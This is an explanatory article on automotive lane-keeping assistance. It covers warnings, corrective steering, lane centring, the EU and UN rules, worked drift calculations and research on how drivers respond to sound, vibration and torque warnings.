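# Lane-keeping and lane-centring assistance: warnings, corrective steering and driver override

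## What lane assistance does and what it is built from

Lane assistance covers functions in cars and vans that help the driver stay in lane. A forward-facing camera films the painted markings, and a computer uses the images to work out the car's position between them. Depending on the model, the car may warn of a drift with a sound or a shake of the steering wheel, steer briefly back into the lane, or steer continuously to stay near the middle. With all of these functions, the driver remains responsible for the driving and can override the car by turning the wheel.

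Suppose a car measuring 1.8 metres across its tyres is travelling down the middle of a straight 3.5-metre lane at 100 km/h, with 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The driver glances down at a phone, and the car turns 0.6 degrees to the right. That angle is hard to notice, but at this speed it carries the car sideways at 0.3 metres per second. The right-hand tyres reach the marking after 2.8 seconds, nearly 80 metres further on, and are 0.3 metres beyond it a second later.

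A car with only lane-departure warning beeps or shakes the wheel at about the time the tyres reach the marking, and does nothing more. If the driver keeps looking at the phone, the car keeps drifting into the next lane or off the road.

If the car also has corrective steering, the steering wheel turns slightly left by itself and the car heads back into the lane. Some cars brake the left-hand wheels instead, with much the same effect. The system then stops intervening, and the driver steers from there.

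With lane centring switched on, the car would probably never have come near the marking. The system steers continuously, so it would have corrected the 0.6-degree angle while the car was still close to the middle of the lane, and the driver might not have noticed.

### Momentary and sustained steering

Corrective steering gives "momentary" steering support and lane centring gives "sustained" support, according to PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024). PARTS is a partnership in which carmakers and the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, pool vehicle data. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale of driving automation most regulators use, counts only sustained control as automation. A car that only steers itself back briefly from the edge of the road is therefore at level 0, as is a car that only warns the driver.

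| Function | When it acts | For how long | Who steers | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning | Near or over the marking | As long as the alert lasts | The driver | 0 |
| Corrective steering | Near or over the marking | Briefly, until the car turns back | The driver, apart from the correction | 0 |
| Lane centring | Throughout, while it is on and detects the lane | Continuously | The car, with the driver supervising | 1 |

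Lane centring becomes level 2 when it runs together with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front. The car then steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver still has to watch the road. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024) states explicitly in the introduction to its rules on such systems that the driver remains responsible.

Most cars that have the more advanced of these functions also have the simpler ones. To compare crash rates, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) grouped cars into those with warning alone, those with warning and corrective steering, and those with warning, corrective steering and lane centring.

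Brochures and research papers use these names less consistently. PARTS (2022) limits "lane keeping assistance" to help near the edge of a clearly marked lane and explicitly excludes lane centring. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, use nearly the same phrase for systems that they judge by how far the car strays from the middle of the lane, which is lane centring. A buyer can recognise lane centring on the road because the wheel makes small movements even when the car is already in the middle of the lane.

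UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, used to distinguish corrective steering, which acts "for a limited duration", from functions that steer continuously. Edwards, Seidl and colleagues (2016) told the European Commission in *Study on the assessment and certification of automated vehicles* that any continuous function had to switch itself off above 12 km/h (a limit of 10 km/h plus 20 per cent), so it was useful for little besides parking. A lane-keeping aid for motorways therefore had to count as corrective. The old text also classed a warning shake of the wheel as corrective steering, even though a shake does not steer the car. Edwards and colleagues thought the 10 km/h limit was no longer justified, provided that regulators replaced it with adequate safety requirements.

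The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) adds one more term, the emergency lane-keeping system, which it defines loosely as help in keeping a safe position at least when a car is leaving its lane and "a collision might be imminent". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021), the system consists of lane-departure warning plus corrective steering, and the correction may work through the steering or the brakes of individual wheels. The tests involve only a drift towards a painted line, with no obstacle or oncoming car. Lane centring is not part of the system, and a carmaker may suppress the emergency system while lane centring or a similar function is steering.

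### Distances, speeds and forces

Engineers and regulators describe a drift partly by the distance to lane marking, which is the sideways gap between the outer edge of the tyre and the inner edge of the marking. For the drifting car, this distance starts at 0.85 metres, reaches zero as the tyre touches the paint, and is negative from then on. The European Commission wants a warning by the time it reaches −0.3 metres.

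Lateral departure velocity is the speed at which the car moves sideways towards the marking, 0.3 metres per second in the example. It depends on the forward speed $v$ and on the angle $\theta$ between the car's heading and the lane:

$$v_{lat} = v \sin\theta$$

The European warning requirement covers drifts from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. At 130 km/h, the slowest of these corresponds to an angle of about 0.16 degrees, which suggests how precisely the car has to measure its heading.

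Time to line crossing is the distance to lane marking, $d$, divided by the lateral departure velocity:

$$t = \frac{d}{v_{lat}}$$

A car 0.3 metres from the lane marking and drifting towards it at 0.3 metres per second will reach it in one second. At 0.1 metres per second it takes three seconds, and at 0.5 only 0.6 seconds. A system that triggers at a fixed distance therefore gives five times as much notice in the slowest of these drifts as in the fastest. Triggering at a fixed time before crossing evens this out, but the time calculation assumes a steady drift, so it is less reliable when the road bends or the driver has already begun to steer.

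Steering torque is the force a driver applies at the rim of the steering wheel multiplied by the wheel's radius. European rules require that a driver be able to override a corrective steering system with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres.

### From the camera to the front wheels

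Nissan's first production system already had the main parts of a lane assistance system. According to *Development of a Lane-Keeping Support System* (2001), a camera unit recognised the white markings ahead and calculated how far the car was from the middle of its lane, an electronic control unit worked out the steering torque needed to bring it back, and an actuator steered the front wheels. Wang and colleagues divide current systems in nearly the same way, into perception, planning and control.

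The camera usually sits high behind the windscreen, where it has a clear view of the road. Software finds the markings in each picture and uses them to build a lane model, a geometric description of how far away the left and right markings are, which way the car points relative to them, and how sharply the road curves. The software then calculates the distance to lane marking and the lateral departure velocity from this model.

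The lane model also needs a measure of its reliability, because markings fade, disappear under snow or stop at junctions. Wang and colleagues read this measure from the data network inside cars and found a code with four values: 0 for no marking, 1 for a clear one, 2 for a blurred one, and 3 for a clear marking of a special type, such as a dashed or yellow line. The dashboard typically shows the driver little more than whether the system currently detects the lane.

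The decision logic then compares the lane model with the thresholds for warning and for correction, and checks whether the drift looks intended. If the driver has indicated and is moving over on purpose, the system withholds its response, which engineers call suppression. The logic also checks speed and whether another function, such as stability control, is already acting on the car. Based on these checks, it does nothing, sends a warning, or requests a certain amount of steering torque or braking.

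In most cars the request goes to the electric power steering, whose motor adds torque to the driver's to make steering easier, for example when parking. Lane assistance uses the same motor to add torque that the driver did not ask for. A shaft connects the front wheels to the steering wheel, so the driver feels the correction through it. Some cars correct with the brakes instead. They slow the wheels on one side, and the uneven drag turns the car towards that side while the steering wheel stays more or less still.

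Older hydraulic power steering uses pressurised fluid and usually has no motor that a computer can command. That is probably why EU law gave cars with hydraulic steering two extra years to comply, during which they needed only lane-departure warning.

Carmakers limit how much torque the motor may add and how fast it may turn the wheel, so that a fault or a misread marking cannot wrench the car out of the driver's control. If the limit is low, the car may not be able to steer hard enough. Wang and colleagues suspect that such limits explain why a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 metres wide in a sharp left-hand bend.

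The last component is a sensor that measures the driver's steering effort. Inside the steering column, a short metal bar twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel against the resistance of the tyres, and the sensor reads the twist as torque. Power steering uses this reading to set how much help to give. Lane assistance uses it to determine whether the driver is steering with a correction or against it, and many cars also use it to guess whether the driver is holding the wheel. This is only a guess because a hand resting on the wheel exerts very little torque.

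### From the Nissan Cima to compulsory fitting

Steering assistance reached customers early, and at Nissan it came before lane-departure warning. Honda (2000) announced in March 2000 that it was the first carmaker to win the Japanese transport minister's approval to test a driver-support system of this kind on public roads. Nissan says it introduced the world's first lane-keeping assistance, a centring system, in its Cima saloon in January 2001. According to Nissan's 2002 annual report, drivers could briefly switch the system off by steering or using the indicator. Honda followed with the Accord in October 2002, according to *Development of a Driver Assistance System* (2003). Nissan dates its first lane-departure warning, which it says was also the first from any carmaker, to 2004. It later added corrective steering, which guides the car back into its lane.

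Since then these functions have become common. In the United States, PARTS counted lane-departure warning on 12.6 per cent of model year 2015 vehicles and 92.5 per cent of model year 2023 vehicles. Over the same years, corrective steering went from 1.4 to 86.3 per cent and lane centring from 0.8 to 53.9 per cent. The figures cover nine carmakers with about 80 per cent of the US market. The carmakers themselves decided which vehicles met the definitions, without any performance test. The figures count factory-fitted systems and don't measure how well they work or whether drivers leave them on. The share of all cars on the road with these systems will rise more slowly, because older cars stay in use. Automotive Fleet reported an estimate by HLDI, a US insurance research institute, that lane-departure warning will not reach 95 per cent of registered vehicles until 2043.

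Since 6 July 2022 the European Union has required new models of car and van to have an emergency lane-keeping system to get type approval, the official certificate that a design meets the rules. The requirement has applied to every new car and van since 7 July 2024, though those with hydraulic steering had until 7 July 2026. The United States has encouraged lane-keeping assistance rather than required it. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to add it to the technologies that its consumer safety ratings recommend (NHTSA, 2025).

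### The main rules

Several sets of rules apply, and they overlap.

- UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment. Session reports on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show a UN working party adopting a proposal in September 2016 to let it cover corrective steering and lane-keeping systems as well as functions limited to 10 km/h.
- UN Regulation 130 covers lane-departure warning, which the EU requires on most buses and lorries.
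- EU Regulation 2021/646 sets the tests for emergency lane-keeping systems on cars and vans, and borrows its catalogue of lane markings from UN Regulation 130.
- ISO 17361 and ISO 11270, voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization, set out performance requirements and test procedures for lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance respectively.
- UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which take over the driving in certain conditions, so that the driver no longer has to supervise.
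- UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a supervising driver beyond the limits of UN Regulation 79. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force on 22 September 2024.

The distinction between the last two is becoming somewhat less clear. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes to Regulation 171. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the changes would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let a car begin overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC, a road-safety campaign group, regards this as risky. Reports on GlobalAutoRegs record that Norway's representative was worried that these extensions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

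## Warnings by sight, sound and touch

A lane-departure warning leaves the steering to the driver, so it has to come early enough for the driver to look up, understand what is happening and turn the wheel. The system may warn at a set distance from the line or a set time before the car would cross it. In both cases, warning earlier gives the driver more time but also produces more warnings for drivers who were in no danger.

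### How early to warn

Take a car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, travelling at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The gap on each side is

$$d = \frac{3.5 - 1.85}{2} = 0.825 \text{ m}$$

If the car drifts at 0.2 metres per second, a tyre that starts 0.825 metres from the marking reaches it after 4.1 seconds and is 0.3 metres over it after 5.6 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, these times fall to 1.7 and 2.3 seconds, and the car travels only 45 metres along the road before the tyre is 0.3 metres over. A heading error of only 1.4 degrees causes the faster drift.

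The driver then takes time to react. Navarro, Deniel and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of lane departure warnings onset and reliability on car drivers' behaviors*, found that distracted drivers in a simulator began to steer 0.88 seconds after a warning sound, on average. If $t_r$ is this reaction time and $d_w$ is the distance to lane marking when the warning comes, the tyre's distance past the marking when the driver starts to steer is

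$$x = v_{lat}\,t_r - d_w$$

| Warning comes | Time since the drift began, at 0.2 and 0.5 m/s | Tyre position when steering starts, at 0.2 m/s | Tyre position when steering starts, at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m before the marking | 2.6 s and 1.1 s | 0.12 m inside the lane | 0.14 m over |
| As the tyre touches it | 4.1 s and 1.7 s | 0.18 m over | 0.44 m over |
| 0.3 m past the marking | 5.6 s and 2.3 s | 0.48 m over | 0.74 m over |

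The bottom row shows the latest warning that European law allows. A similar car in the middle of the next lane is 0.825 metres from the lane marking, so in the faster drift the gap between the two cars would be less than 0.1 metres plus the width of the marking when the driver begins to steer. The drifting car then keeps moving sideways until the steering has turned it.

An early threshold avoids this but can cause unnecessary warnings. AutoVision News describes a University of Iowa study of drowsy drivers in which the car warned the driver whenever it came within 12 inches (about 0.3 metres) of a line and the driver had not signalled. That is reasonable in a wide lane, but a 2-metre-wide van in the middle of a 3-metre lane has only half a metre on each side, so the same threshold would warn a driver who strayed 0.2 metres from the middle.

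A time threshold gives the same notice in fast and slow drifts, but it can trigger warnings for harmless movements. A one-second threshold would warn the driver of a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second when the tyre was still half a metre from the marking. Drivers often make such small movements and correct them without thinking. In *Driving Simulator Tests of Lane Departure Collision Avoidance Systems*, Tijerina, Jackson and colleagues (1996) found that time-based triggers and early thresholds both produced more warnings. On average, the drivers they tested were lukewarm about the systems.

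Navarro and colleagues compared early and late warnings. Their 36 participants drove a simulator at 90 km/h while reading verbs aloud from a screen below and to the right of their line of sight. During some of the reading tasks, the simulator turned the car by one degree, making it drift at about 0.44 metres per second. A sound imitating a rumble strip, the grooves cut beside some lanes, played either when the front tyre touched the marking or when the tyre was completely past it. Drivers spent 4.17 seconds outside the lane after the early sound, 4.73 seconds after the late one and 5.64 seconds with no sound. They also trusted the early warning more, rating it 6.75 out of 10 against 5.94 for the late one. The experiment probably understates the benefit of a warning, because in the runs without sound the word screen went blank at the moment a warning would have played, which also gave drivers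 a reason to look up.

### What European law requires

Under the European Commission's rules, lane-departure warning must work at least between 65 and 130 km/h, so a car need not warn in slow town traffic. When a car drifts sideways at 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, the warning must come by the time the car is 0.3 metres past the marking. The rules set no earliest point, so carmakers can set the warning to come while the car is still well inside the lane.

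The requirement covers solid and dashed markings in good condition on straight, flat, dry roads. It applies by day and by night, but not in fog or when the sun blinds the camera. In the approval test, a driver holds the car at about 70 km/h and lets it drift gently across a marking, twice to each side at different rates. Carmakers can use documents to show that the system meets the requirement across the rest of the speed range. If the owner can adjust the timing of the warning, the testers use the setting that gives the warning latest.

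The driver must be able to notice the warning, and the carmaker can achieve this in two ways:

- The car gives at least two of a visual, an acoustic and a haptic signal, which is one that the driver feels.
- The car gives a single acoustic or haptic signal that indicates the side towards which it is drifting.

A light alone never meets the two-signal requirement. Corrective steering counts as a haptic signal, so a car that steers itself back and flashes a symbol meets the requirement without making a sound. The law does not require correction at dashed lines or in the slowest drifts, but a car that does not correct there needs a second signal besides the light.

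Australia based its rule on the European text. A draft of the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 107/00* (2022) repeats the speed range, the 0.3-metre limit and the choice of signals. It differs in small ways. For example, testers must load the car to its maximum permitted mass, whereas in the European test the carmaker and the testers agree on the load.

### Telling a drift from a lane change

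Drivers often cross lane markings on purpose, and the European rules require carmakers to keep warnings for intended manoeuvres to a minimum. The clearest sign of intent is the indicator, and a warning system can stay silent when it is on. In the University of Minnesota study *Human Factors of Vehicle-Based Lane Departure Warning Systems*, Edwards, Cooper and Ton (2015) count this as an advantage over real rumble strips, which shake every car that crosses them, even if the driver has signalled.

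The European rules allow a system to suppress warnings after any driver action that indicates an intention to leave the lane, but they do not list those actions. Each carmaker must tell the approval authority what its system detects, how it decides to suppress a warning and, where possible, the limit values it uses. The authority's testers then check that unintended drifts within the test range would still produce a warning. Because that range ends at a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, a carmaker has some room to treat faster movement as deliberate, such as the average 0.7 metres per second of a driver who moves 3.5 metres into the next lane in five seconds. A system that does this might not warn a distracted driver who veers off sharply.

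A car sometimes has little evidence that a driver is crossing a lane line on purpose. In *Blind flight*, Roßmeier, Grabsch and Rimini-Döring (2005) reviewed video of every warning in a simulator study at Bosch, the car-parts maker. In the part of the study with 19 drivers, the system gave 813 warnings. The researchers attributed 373 (46 per cent) to deliberate departures, such as cutting a bend. Another 180 followed moments of sleep, 237 followed inattention (including doubtful cases), and 23 were system errors. The researchers had designed the long, foggy and monotonous drive to make people sleepy, so the deliberate share is probably higher on ordinary roads.

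Few drivers would indicate before cutting a bend, and a better camera would do little to prevent the warning because the car really does cross the line. The European Commission considers it particularly difficult for current technology to tell whether a driver is crossing a dashed line on purpose, so it requires only a warning there, not corrective steering.

### Lights, sounds, vibration and torque pulses

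Drivers respond quickly to a light if they see it. *Response Times for Visual, Auditory and Vibrotactile Directional Cues* (2015) measured how fast people in a driving simulator responded to a signal meaning left or right. On average, they took 570 milliseconds with a visual signal, alone or combined with others, 650 with a sound and 740 with a vibration. The visual figure includes only signals that the driver noticed, which is a serious limitation for a system meant for people who are looking elsewhere or falling asleep.

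Sound reaches a driver who is looking away, and it can convey a meaning. The Bosch researchers first tried a recording of a real rumble strip, but no listener could identify it. They then built an artificial version and adjusted it until listeners no longer had consistent complaints. Passengers also hear a chime or a rumble, but only the driver feels a vibrating seat.

A fair comparison of sound and touch warnings should use signals that feel equally strong. The Western Transportation Institute's *Haptic and Auditory Interfaces as a Collision Avoidance Technique* is unusual in checking this. Volunteers first adjusted a vibrating seat until the vibration seemed as strong as a 68-decibel rumble sound. Fifteen people then drove a simulator. While they looked over their shoulder to memorise letters on a card, a simulated gust pushed the car out of its lane. Drivers reacted faster to the seat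 alone than to the sound or to both together. The sound also led to the largest steering movements, a possible sign of overcorrection. Drivers found the seat alone the least annoying, but they preferred the combination overall and trusted it most.

This disagrees with the slower response to vibration in the left-or-right test, though the tasks were different. Reviews of the wider literature favour touch, with exceptions. Beruscha, Augsburg and Manstetten (2011), in *Haptic warning signals at the steering wheel*, surveyed more than 20 studies and cited six in which haptic signals outperformed sound and one in which sound did better. They warn that the studies are hard to compare because the signals were very different and the number of participants ranged from 3 to 64, and they treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

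Engineers can make the steering wheel shake in two ways. Small motors with off-centre weights, like those in a mobile phone, can vibrate the rim at up to 200 cycles per second without turning it. Alternatively, the power-steering motor can twist the wheel back and forth at less than 20 cycles per second. Many drivers associate either sensation with a rumble strip, so they understand why the car is warning them, but they can't tell which way to steer unless the designers add a directional cue.

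A torque pulse shows the driver which way to steer, because the motor briefly pushes the wheel towards the middle of the lane. In the studies that Beruscha and colleagues surveyed, the pulses were about 0.5 to 3 newton-metres and lasted one to four seconds. These torques are far below the 9.5 newton-metres that a driver may need to override corrective steering on a typical wheel. The pulse is meant to prompt the driver, although on most cars it can also move the front wheels slightly.

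Drivers easily confuse a weak steering pulse with normal road forces. A Ford experiment showed this with people who had not slept for 23 hours and drove a moving simulator for three hours. The news release *Lane departure warning systems help drowsy drivers avoid crashes* (2006) reported that torque, a rumble sound, wheel vibration and flashing red lights each almost halved reaction time, and that vibration combined with torque worked best. Beruscha and colleagues add that these drivers missed 32 per cent of the torque warnings but fewer than 2 per cent of the wheel oscillations. A third of the drivers' reactions were to torque warnings that the car had not given.

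Stronger torque is easier to notice but more intrusive, and drivers' preferences differ. In one test-track study in the survey, 8 of 28 drivers wanted more torque than the designers had chosen, some of them 50 per cent more, and three wanted less. Adding a steady push to an oscillating wheel makes the direction clearer, but drivers in a series of French experiments liked this signal least, saying it was intrusive and made them feel they were losing control. In the same research, 56 per cent of drivers rated a vibration in the wheel or the seat as the best warning.

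### Steering the wrong way

A driver who is drifting to the right and reacts by steering right leaves the lane even sooner. Several experiments counted such responses.

| Signal | Situation | Wrong-way responses | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumble sound from the side of the drift | Drivers dozing in a simulator | 11 of 156 | Roßmeier and colleagues |
| The same sound, followed by a bell | Drivers dozing in a simulator | 14 of 145 | Roßmeier and colleagues |
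| Steady torque with oscillation | Test track | 7% | Beruscha and colleagues |
| Pulsing torque | Drivers did not know its meaning | 50% | Beruscha and colleagues |
| Pulsing torque | Drivers knew its meaning | At least 25% | Beruscha and colleagues |
| Rumble strips on the centre line | Simulator | 27% of drivers | Western Transportation Institute |

A plausible cause of the high rates for pulsing torque is that a sudden pull on the wheel feels like a gust of wind, which experienced drivers automatically steer against. American drivers mostly know rumble strips from the right-hand edge of the road, where the correct response is to steer left. At the centre line, steering left takes them into oncoming traffic.

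Drivers may also steer in response to a warning sound before they have properly seen the road. Roßmeier and colleagues used a camera to time how long dozing drivers took to steer after opening their eyes. In 35 of 77 cases the delay was 0.19 seconds or less, too short for a reaction to something seen. Most of these quick movements went the right way, so the sound seems to have prompted the steering directly. However, all 77 cases came from two drivers, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

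A German research project used the wrong-way reflex. Its system jerked the steering wheel so that drivers reflexively turned it in the opposite direction, and some responded within 60 to 70 milliseconds. Beruscha and colleagues think designers should reserve this for emergencies, because drivers cannot hold back a reflex.

Designers must also choose which side vibrates or sounds. According to *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, a review of car technology, they usually choose the side the car is drifting towards. Citroën's early seat-vibration system worked this way. Tandonnet, Burle and colleagues (2014), in *Tactile stimulations and wheel rotation responses*, argue that the signal should come from the opposite side, because people find it more natural to turn towards a signal than away from it.

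In one experiment, 20 people turned a computer steering wheel in response to a vibration on one wrist. Those who first learned to turn towards the vibration were about 20 milliseconds faster with that rule than with the opposite one, and made fewer than half as many wrong-way turns. Those who learned the opposite rule first showed no clear advantage for either. A delay of 20 milliseconds matters little, since a car drifting at 0.5 metres per second moves one centimetre in that time. The difference in wrong-way turns is more of a concern, but the experiment did not involve a drifting car or a vibrating seat, and the rule people learn first seems to matter as much as which side vibrates.

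Newer evidence on spoken warnings also supports telling drivers where to go. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, had 48 drivers take over from assisted driving in a simulator and steer to avoid a truck. The drivers reacted faster and more accurately to "left" or "right" than to "look", and did best when the word named the free lane. Avoiding a truck differs from recovering from a drift, so this is only indirect evidence for lane warnings.

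### Unwanted warnings and the replies to them

Beruscha and colleagues cite a German estimate that a lane-departure warning system detects, on average, 50 to 80 imminent departures per 1,000 kilometres of car driving. Someone who drives 12,000 kilometres a year would therefore get 600 to 960 warnings, and almost none of those departures would have ended in a crash. A few warnings are false because the car misread the road. Many more are correct but unwanted, as when a driver cuts a bend on an empty road.

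Pointless warnings are arguably harmful, and not just irritating, because they erode trust. A driver who hears many of them learns to ignore them or switches the system off, and then gets no help when the car drifts dangerously. In a survey that Navarro and colleagues cite, 343 British, Swedish and Chinese drivers rated the usefulness of ten information systems for cars. Lane-departure warning came last, with 2.67 out of 5.

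Designers can reduce unwanted warnings by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss some real drifts. They have traditionally preferred too many warnings to too few, reasoning that a driver can ignore a false warning while a missed one may be immediately dangerous. Navarro and colleagues came to the opposite view after testing the effects of missed warnings. Their system worked every time for one group of 12 drivers and failed to warn in one or two of six drifts for the other two groups. When it first failed, drivers stayed outside the lane about as long as people without any system. In the next drift with a working warning, they returned as quickly as drivers whose system had never failed.

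Missed warnings did not make the drivers dislike early ones either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the system also gave false warnings, and drivers found early warnings more annoying than late ones. This difference disappeared when every warning was justified. Navarro and colleagues conclude that designers should cut false warnings as far as possible, even if the system then misses more drifts.

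The Minnesota experiment by Edwards and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Sixty drivers dealt with simulated gusts while a seat that vibrated on the side of the drift warned them in 100, 90 or 70 per cent of cases. They returned to the lane sooner with the system on than off. Those who later drove without it continued to stray less, which the researchers took as a sign that they had not come to rely on it. But by then they had also had a lot of practice with the gusts, which could explain the improvement just as well. The case for accepting missed warnings is reasonable, but both experiments lasted a few hours at most and cannot show what a driver does after a year of warnings.

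Another option is a signal that bothers people less. Beruscha and colleagues cite a study in which drivers tolerated unnecessary warnings through touch that they would not have accepted as sounds. Some designers have also tried warning in stages, with a mild signal first and a stronger one only if the drift continues. This seems to work for drowsy drivers. In *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (2026, first released in 2022), Brown, Gasper and colleagues tested 48 people in a simulator at night, and alerts that became stronger in stages led to fewer drowsy lane departures than single alerts.

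A lane drift leaves much less time for a staged warning than drowsiness does. Roßmeier and colleagues found that sleepy drivers reacted in an average of 0.64 seconds to a rumble sound followed 0.4 seconds later by a bell, and in 0.44 seconds to the rumble alone. They had expected the added bell to wake drivers faster. Some drivers found the two-part signal confusing or startling. One driver supplied 125 of the 156 cases without the bell, so the size of the difference may be due more to that driver than to the signal.

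To limit annoyance, European law requires that drivers be able to silence the sound easily without turning off the warning system or the corrective steering. This gives them a milder option than switching off the whole system, which takes at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button. The system comes back on the next time the driver starts the car. But if a car warns only with a chime and a light, silencing the chime leaves just the light, which a driver looking at a phone is unlikely to see.

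## Corrective steering at the edge of the lane

Unlike a warning, which works only if the driver reacts in time, corrective steering turns the car back whether or not the driver reacts. Much therefore depends on when the car starts to steer and how hard.

### One correction, step by step

The car in the earlier example is 1.85 metres wide and travels at 72 km/h in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane. It drifts to the right at 0.5 metres per second. A correction might go as follows, though each carmaker chooses its own steering values.

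1. The system triggers when the right-hand tyres are 0.2 metres from the marking, 0.4 seconds before they would touch it. The driver has neither indicated nor steered, so the system has no reason to suppress the correction.
2. The software plans a return path. The path first stops the drift and then takes the car back into the lane at a shallow angle, with a sideways acceleration of at most 0.5 metres per second squared.
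3. The power-steering motor builds up its torque over half a second. The car moves another 0.23 metres to the right in this time, because the steering has only begun to turn it.
4. The motor holds the torque, and 0.75 seconds later the car is parallel to the lane with its tyres 0.17 metres past the marking. The motor keeps steering for about a third of a second more, so that the car begins to head left.
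5. The motor lets its torque fall to zero over half a second. The tyres are now back at the marking, 2.1 seconds after the trigger, and the car is moving left at 0.3 metres per second. The driver steers from there.

The motor changes its torque gradually because drivers tend to resist a sudden pull on the wheel.

The sideways acceleration comes from the same formula as a braking distance. To stop a drift of 0.5 metres per second within a distance $s$ of 0.25 metres, the car needs

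$$a = \frac{v_{lat}^2}{2s} = \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 0.25} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This is about a twentieth of the acceleration due to gravity, and it stops the drift in one second. At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, the car then follows a curve of radius

$$R = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{20^2}{0.5} = 800 \text{ m}$$

That is a gentle bend, which takes about 3 degrees of steering-wheel movement on a typical car, or slightly more because the tyres slip a little. At higher speeds the same correction needs a gentler curve, but the car travels further along the road before the drift stops.

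| Speed | Radius of the curve | Distance along the road |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 800 m | 20 m |
| 100 km/h | about 1,540 m | 28 m |
| 130 km/h | about 2,610 m | 36 m |

These figures assume that the car reaches its full sideways acceleration at once. The half-second build-up of torque lengthens the stopping distance from 0.25 to 0.37 metres. If the system waited until the tyre touched the marking, the car would run 0.37 metres past it, which is more than European law allows. The system must therefore start steering at least 0.07 metres before the marking, or steer harder.

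At the end of the correction the car is still moving left. If the driver does not steer, the left-hand tyres reach the opposite marking 5.5 seconds later and the system has to correct again. The car can keep drifting from one side of the lane to the other in this way. Designers can prevent this by making the system steer slightly the other way at the end, so that the car finishes parallel to the markings, but each correction then lasts longer.

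### Correcting with the brakes

Some cars make the same correction by braking the wheels on one side, which costs a little speed.

If the brakes apply 1,000 newtons to the left-hand wheels, 0.8 metres from the car's centre line, the turning effect on the car is 800 newton-metres. The same force slows a 1,500-kilogram car at 0.67 metres per second squared, so it loses about 2.4 km/h each second.

Carmakers can steer a car back into its lane by braking single wheels, using parts the car already has for stability control. This makes the method practical for cars with hydraulic steering. However, the driver feels the car turn and slow but gets no cue through the steering wheel about which way to turn it.

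### The European limit and its test

Under the European Commission's rules, the correction must keep the car from going more than 0.3 metres past a solid line, at least between 70 and 130 km/h and whatever load the car is carrying. Up to 100 km/h, it must do this for drifts of 0.2 to 0.5 metres per second. Above 100 km/h, the upper limit falls to 0.3 metres per second, probably because a small steering movement has a stronger effect at high speed, which makes a mistaken correction more dangerous. When a car slows from above 70 km/h, the function must stay active until the speed drops below 65 km/h, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly near 70 km/h.

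Corrective steering is much harder than lane-departure warning, because the system must have stopped the drift by the point at which a warning only has to begin.

The requirement applies in the same good conditions as the one for warnings, but not in storms or below 5 °C. Bends are probably the most serious omission. Suppose the road bends to the left with a radius of 800 metres, and a driver at 72 km/h lets the steering wheel return to straight ahead. The car's sideways speed towards the outer marking then grows by 0.5 metres per second every second. The tyres reach the marking after 1.8 seconds, at a sideways speed of 0.9 metres per second. This is almost twice the fastest drift in the rules, and the system would have to steer round the bend as well as stop the drift.

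In the approval test, the car first travels at 72 km/h on a dry track in daylight, parallel to a solid line. It then follows a curve with a radius of at least 1,200 metres to build up a sideways speed of 0.2 or 0.5 metres per second, and runs straight towards the line with no force on the steering wheel, for example with the driver's hands off it. Testers do this at both sideways speeds and on both sides. If the owner can adjust the timing of corrections, testers choose the setting that corrects latest.

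The moment when the testers release the wheel matters because the system might treat the steering that starts the drift as a deliberate manoeuvre and withhold its correction. The testers also have little room in which to let go. On the tightest permitted curve, the car needs 1.5 seconds and 0.375 metres of sideways movement to reach a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. If it started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, less than half a metre then remains before the marking. The carmaker therefore tells the testers where to release the wheel.

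A car can pass with four test runs at a single speed. Carmakers can use documents to show that the system also works at 130 km/h and at drift rates between the two tested, so the quality of an approval depends heavily on how closely the authority reads those documents.

### Why only solid lines

Drivers may legally cross a dashed line, and a correction there would push against a driver changing lanes without indicating. The European Commission was concerned that unnecessary corrections would prompt drivers to switch the system off and so lose its protection at solid lines as well.

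Where a road has no markings, the rules require neither a warning nor a correction. The Commission reasoned that existing systems rely on detecting markings, so nobody could guarantee how they would perform on unmarked roads.

The rules allow carmakers to provide corrective steering in both situations but don't require it. On a country road with a dashed centre line and no edge lines, a car that does only what the rules require could drift on to the verge without a correction or even a warning, and into oncoming traffic with only a warning. The argument about deliberate crossings is strong on motorways, where drivers change lanes all the time, but weaker on two-lane roads, where they have less reason to cross the centre line and an accidental crossing can end in a head-on collision.

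### When the car keeps correcting

A car that corrected itself quietly could hide the fact that its driver had stopped steering. European law therefore requires stronger signals as corrections become longer or more frequent:

- At every correction, the car immediately shows a visual signal. The signal lasts for at least one second, or for the whole correction if that is longer.
- If a correction lasts more than 10 seconds, the car sounds an alert until the correction ends, unless the driver does something that indicates an intention to leave the lane.
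- If the car makes two or more corrections in a row within 180 seconds and the driver does not steer, it sounds an alert during the second and every later one.
- From the third correction on, each alert must last at least 10 seconds longer than the one before.

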